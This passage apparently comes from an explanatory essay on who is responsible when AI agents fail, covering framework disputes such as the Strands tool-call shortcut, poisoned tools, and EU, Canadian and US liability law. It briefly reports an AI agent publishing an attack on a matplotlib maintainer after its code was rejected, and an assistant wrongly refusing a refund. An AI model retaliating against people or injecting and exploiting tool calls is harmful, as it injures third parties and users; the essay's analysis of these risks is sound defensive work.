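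The best argument for Anthropic's position is that the function exists to start programs. On a personal computer, someone who can edit the configuration can usually run commands anyway, so the function gives them no new power. The official code receives a command as text, which doesn't show whether it came from the computer's owner or from a stranger's web form. GPT Researcher's developers knew that the commands came from their users.

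OX's best argument is that so many projects made the same mistake that the design probably led them to it. Its researchers went through more than 30 separate disclosures, which produced 10 CVEs rated high or critical, and they ran commands on six companies' live services. They argued that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the same danger in official code they trust.

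Anthropic's point about permission is convincing for a program on the user's own computer, but it doesn't fit GPT Researcher, where the user who approved the command might not own the machine. Still, OX's case doesn't point to an easy repair. A list of permitted programs could fail as it did in Google's project, where git could start other programs. The official code could instead refuse to start any command unless the developer had written it into the application or deliberately turned on a setting whose name warned of the danger. That would break some existing programs, but it would alert their developers to the danger before an attacker discovered it.

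### A shortcut in Strands

The other dispute concerns the shortcut that AWS left in its open-source Strands library. If the last message in the conversation is a tool call, the library runs it directly. The researchers who reported the shortcut told The Hacker News that AWS considered it the customer's part of "shared responsibility". Cloud companies use this phrase to mean that they secure their own service and customers secure what they build on it.

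AWS has a reasonable case. Strands runs inside the customer's program, and the customer decides who may write to the conversation's history. Programs that pause for approval also need a shortcut like this one. AWS fixed the service where it received the messages itself, and in a new documentation page it plainly describes the behavior and tells developers not to build the history from text that callers can influence.

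The case for changing the library is stronger. Just above the shortcut, Strands has narrower code that restores a tool call the agent itself saved before a pause. This suggests that many programs could resume safely without the broader shortcut. In April, someone proposed removing the shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. Google and Vercel both changed their code to check where a tool call came from.

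If the researchers are right that AWS built its managed service on Strands, AWS exposed the shortcut to outsiders in its own product. In that case, it can hardly expect every customer to use the library more carefully than the company that wrote it.

### Where to fix a fault

The two disputes suggest two principles. One is to fix a fault where a single change protects the most users, which favors OX and the Strands researchers. The other is to leave a decision to whoever knows how people will use the software, which favors Anthropic and AWS.

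These conflict less than they seem to, because a maintainer can choose a safe default and let developers change it. Suppose 1,000 applications use a component with an unsafe default, and the developers of 90 percent of them read the warning and protect themselves, leaving 100 exposed. If the maintainer makes the default safe and 30 developers turn the old behavior back on because they need it, at most 30 of the updated applications are exposed, and their developers know why.

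Other failures are harder to assign:

| Failure | Who could prevent it | Who could detect it | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe default, such as the Strands shortcut | The framework maintainer | Outside researchers; the application developer, by testing | The maintainer, by changing the default; application developers, by updating |
| Poisoned tool, such as postmark-mcp | The application developer, by checking the publisher and pinning the version; an honest supplier, by guarding its credentials | Companies that scan packages; the application developer, by comparing versions | The package index, by removing it; the application developer, by uninstalling it and replacing exposed keys |
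| Excessive permission, such as a payment key that can send money to anyone | The application developer who asks for the key; the deployer who grants it | The deployer, by reviewing what each key allows | The deployer, by issuing a narrower key |
| Model error, such as refusing a valid refund | The model provider, in part; the application developer, with checks in code | The customer, who complains; the deployer, from its records | The provider, for every application; the application developer, for this one |
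| Late patching, as with Langflow | The maintainer, with prompt fixes that don't break programs; the application developer, by installing them | The application developer or deployer, from a component inventory | Whoever runs the server |

Assigning responsibility to whoever can protect the most users with one change works well for unsafe defaults. It works badly for a poisoned tool, because the supplier who could make that change is the attacker. The package index is the next best place to act, since it can at least stop new installations. When users are late to patch, the maintainer has already released the fix, but it protects only those who have installed it.

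Whoever knows how an agent will be used should limit its permissions. Only the shop knows that its assistant never needs to pay a new account, so the shop should set that limit. But it can do so only if the payment service offers a key that blocks such payments.

Providers and developers share responsibility for model errors. A provider can improve the model for everyone but can't promise that a mistake will never recur, so a developer who has to enforce a deadline should still do it in code. If the application wrongly refuses a user's request, waiting for a better model would be a poor excuse.

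However, the party that knows the most may not be able to act on it. The lamp shop knows its returns policy better than anyone, but it may not employ a programmer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The business that uses the AI system would still have primary responsibility, but its suppliers would answer for the risks they shape. This is more realistic than either simple principle, though the parties can disagree about each of the four factors.

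*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how each company in a chain can plausibly blame another, which leaves the injured person in a "nobody's fault" environment. The customer with the cracked lamp can't be expected to know whether the model, a poisoned note or a faulty package caused the refusal. The shop can pay her first and look for the cause afterwards, since it took her money and has her order on file.

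### An agent without a known operator

All of this assumes that the injured person can find the deployer. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, after the maintainer rejected its proposed code change. The person running the agent was hard to identify. Neither the agent's account nor its writing showed the maintainer who had set it up or what instructions it had received.

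The operator's instructions matter because ordering the attack is very different from giving the agent a combative personality and then not watching it, and a model error would be different again. An outsider can't reliably tell which of these happened without the operator's records. The operator is also best placed to stop the agent from doing it again.

A commercial model provider might be able to match the agent's output to a paying account, and a website might know who registered the agent's profile. Neither would normally give that information to a stranger, for good privacy reasons. If the agent ran on a downloaded model, there might be no provider to ask.

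Agents could carry better identification. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its web requests cryptographically, so that websites could confirm their origin. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. A signature would identify the product, though not necessarily the person using it, and give the maintainer a company to contact. Someone running an open-source agent could leave the signature out.

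The website hosting the attack could remove it without knowing who was behind it, but the maintainer could get an apology or compensation only from someone they could identify.

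## Who is responsible in law

The matplotlib maintainer or the lamp shop's customer might find a company to blame and still have no legal claim against it. Some laws impose duties before anything goes wrong, such as checking a component or reporting a flaw, and a regulator can fine a company that neglects them even if nobody is hurt. Liability law determines who must compensate an injured person afterwards, and a company may owe compensation even if it broke no safety rule.

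The European Union has detailed rules of both kinds. Its AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act impose duties in advance, and its new Product Liability Directive governs compensation. Each law has its own definitions, so the same refund assistant can be covered by one law but not another.

### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A company such as OpenAI, whose models serve many purposes, is the provider of a general-purpose model and must give documentation to the businesses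 that build on it.

If the lamp shop buys a finished assistant, the developer who sells it is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop hires someone to build the assistant and runs it under its own name, the shop is both provider and deployer. Calling OpenAI's model doesn't make the shop the provider of that model.

The heaviest duties, including risk management and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the high-risk uses. Handling refunds for lamps is not a high-risk use, so the main duty the Act imposes for the assistant is to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI.

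A shop that buys an assistant could become its provider in law, without writing any new code, by using it to rank job applicants. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

The developer who sold the assistant then stops being the provider of that system. The developer still has to hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless they clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the manual saying so could therefore leave the shop with all of a provider's duties and no right to the developer's help.

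Companies that supply a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access they will give. This rule exempts suppliers who publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence. LangChain would not need such an agreement with the shop for its free library, even if the library ran the applicant ranking. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so a company that publishes an open one still needs the agreement.

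The Act's other open-source exemptions have similar limits. A free and open-source AI system is exempt until somebody puts it on the market as a high-risk system, but even before then it must comply with the Act's bans and transparency rules. Publishers of open general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

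### The delay until 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. It came into force six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the applicant ranking, and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in other products. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

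It also divides the supervision of assembled systems. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises a system whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying general-purpose model. This includes OpenAI's own agents. If an independent developer builds an assistant on an OpenAI model, national authorities still supervise the assistant, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the assistant and the model together cause an incident, each authority may see only part of it.

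### Care for components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. From December 11, 2027, when most of the Act applies, manufacturers will have to take reasonable care over every component they build in, including free ones whose authors have no duties of their own. The Act suggests checking a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases, or running extra tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component has to tell its maintainer, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it writes.

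The Act requires a component inventory, but the inventory has to cover only top-level dependencies. The refund assistant's minimum inventory would include the framework but not LiteLLM, so it would not have shown whether the shop had installed the malicious release.

Products will have to ship with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws. If a commercial framework has a dangerous default, a warning in the documentation may no longer be enough.

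The Act may not cover the refund assistant itself, because of where it runs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's July 2026 guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses. An assistant on the shop's website is therefore outside the Act. If the shop sells or gives customers an app to install, the Act covers the app and any service the shop built that the app needs to work.

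### Open-source stewards

The European Commission explains that free software is in scope only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The Act treats a free component as commercial only if its original maker monetizes it, for example by using a software platform to sell other services. This rule is hard to apply to a framework like LangChain, whose library is free but whose company sells tracing and hosting to its users. An authority could reasonably classify LangChain as a manufacturer, or decide that it monetizes only the separate services, not the library.

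The Act creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organizations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, seems to fit. Stewards will have to adopt a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, and report some flaws and incidents, but authorities can't fine them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the Commission's guidance doesn't specify whether an organization that supports a project only incidentally is also a steward. A package index such as PyPI doesn't become a distributor simply by hosting packages.

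### Reporting since September 2026

One part of the Act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They report through a website described in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. Manufacturers also have to inform affected users.

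The duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, according to a second article by Addleshaw Goddard. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, because the duty starts only when they learn of one.

An incident is severe if it could put malicious code into users' systems. The hijacking of Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026 fits that description. Whether Microsoft had to report it under the Act depends on whether the free framework counts as a commercial product. The Act's fines for failing to report don't apply until December 2027. They can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

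### Software as a product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Earlier products stay under the old law, but a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules. Suppose the shop launched an assistant in November 2026 that only drafted replies, and an update in January lets it pay refunds. If the new function creates a risk not foreseen in the original risk assessment, the updated assistant probably counts as a new product.

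A directive takes effect through national laws, and each member state has until December 9, 2026 to pass one. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but customers generally can't sue a private company on the directive alone. Customers therefore have to check what their own country has enacted.

The new rules treat software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. They cover the website assistant that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

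The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer who ships an unsafe agent with a page of warnings would therefore still be liable to the people it injures.

### Components and free code

If a commercial component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the product's manufacturer or the component's. The component maker has a defence if it can show that the product's design was at fault. A framework vendor could argue, for example, that its tool-calling loop was sound and that the application developer had connected it to a bank account without any checks.

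Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the recitals make the manufacturer, not the software's author, liable for defects in the software. This protects volunteers and gives companies that use their work a strong reason to inspect it.

Manufacturers are liable only for components they supply or whose connection they authorize. Making a connection technically possible isn't enough. The maker of a chat program that accepts any MCP server might therefore not be liable for a bad server that a user found independently. If the maker presents the server as part of its product, the maker probably would be liable.

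A company with several suppliers can agree with them by contract how to divide the cost of any compensation. A small software firm may ask the manufacturer to waive its right to recover money from the firm, which helps the firm sell to larger companies. These contracts cannot reduce what the injured person receives.

### Proving what an agent did

Once a customer has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's prompts and tool calls. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

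If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after full disclosure, the customer has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such complexity. The company can still rebut the resulting presumption, and a complete record of tool calls would be its best evidence.

These rules make claims easier to prove but cover only a few types of damage. They cover death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. They exclude privacy breaches and pure economic loss, which is a loss of money without any of the covered damage. Most mistakes by a refund assistant fall into these last two groups.

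### A poisoned tool and €20,000

Suppose the lamp shop is a company in the EU. In January 2027 it launches an early version of its own refund assistant, which can read every order and pay money into any bank account. It checks deliveries with a package that the parcel company supplies as part of its paid service. Attackers steal the parcel company's publishing token and release a poisoned version. The assistant then sends them the details of 2,000 customers, along with 400 refunds that the shop owed, at an average of €50 each:

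400 × €50 = €20,000.

| Who acts | Against whom | What they seek | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | The shop | Her €50 refund | The shop owed it to her |
| A customer | The shop, and possibly the parcel company | Compensation for the leak | A breach of data protection law, and harm that resulted from it |
| The shop | The parcel company | The €20,000 and the cost of cleaning up | A broken promise in their contract, and a loss that resulted from it |
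| The data protection authority | The shop, and possibly the parcel company | A fine, or an order to improve security | A breach of data protection law, even if no customer lost money |
| The cybersecurity authority | The parcel company | A report within 24 hours | The parcel company knew about the incident |

Paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt to someone else, so the shop still owes the customer her €50 refund, and she doesn't need to know which component failed. The shop has to pay the €20,000 a second time.

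For the leak, she would use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organization must prove its measures were appropriate. It also accepted that people can be compensated for a well-founded fear that their data will be misused. So the shop would have to explain why a program that needed one order at a time could send out 2,000 customers' details.

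The Product Liability Directive covers neither the missing refund nor the leak.

The result changes if the poisoned package also runs in the shop's phone app and deletes a customer's family photos, which cost €600 to recover. That is destruction of private data, so she can claim the €600 from the shop as the app's manufacturer. The attackers' involvement doesn't reduce what the shop owes. If she has a free backup, she probably has no material loss. If she also uses the photos for work, the directive doesn't cover them.

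Her claim against the parcel company is less certain. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it didn't put the product on the market, and here the attackers released the poisoned version against the company's will. But a court might answer that poor protection of the publishing token was partly to blame. If the package had been a volunteer's free project, only the shop would be liable.

### What the shop can recover

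The directive compensates only natural persons, so the shop, as a company, can't use it. Its best claim is under its contract with the parcel company, but commercial software contracts often cap liability. If the cap is one year's fees and the shop pays €30 a month for the service, the most it can recover is

12 × €30 = €360,

or less than 2 percent of its loss.

Without a contract, the shop would have to rely on national negligence law. German law rarely compensates pure economic loss caused by negligence, while French law does so more readily. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

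A free package usually comes with a licence that disclaims all responsibility. LangChain's library uses the MIT licence, which provides software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any claim or damages. Some national laws don't let such a clause cover deliberate or grossly negligent harm, but the shop probably couldn't recover anything for a volunteer's ordinary mistake. The customer never accepted the licence, so it doesn't affect her claims against the shop.

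The shop could also sue the attackers, if anyone can find them, or claim on insurance that covers computer fraud. A regulator's fine won't compensate the shop, because the money goes to the state.

Under the GDPR, the shop itself has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering a leak like this one, and tell customers if the leak puts them at high risk. Legal action under the AI Act is unlikely, since refunds aren't a high-risk use.

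### Canada and the United States

Courts outside the EU have begun to hear similar excuses. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) came before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, he could not, and the airline refused him the reduced fare.

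Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and nobody asked the tribunal to divide the blame between the airline and its software suppliers.

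Moffatt's loss was purely financial. The tribunal could compensate it because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which covers money lost by relying on careless advice. A shop whose assistant wrongly promised a refund could face a similar claim.

A California statute, AB 316, blocks a related excuse. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording could cover a model provider and an application developer as well as a shop. But the statute doesn't make any of them automatically liable. Each can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault.

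In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims over her son's death against Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used. The judge also let her pursue Google as an alleged component maker, based on her claim that it had helped integrate its models into the product. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The ruling suggests that a company that supplies a model may have to defend such claims, though Google's alleged role went well beyond selling access to one.

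### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, assign responsibility to specific people, and require human approval at important points. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too readily, which is consistent with Anthropic's findings about tired approvers.

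The framework is voluntary and doesn't create a right to compensation. It could still matter in a dispute, because a court deciding whether a shop took reasonable care may look at official advice. A shop that let its assistant pay any bank account without approval would find it hard to justify not following that advice.
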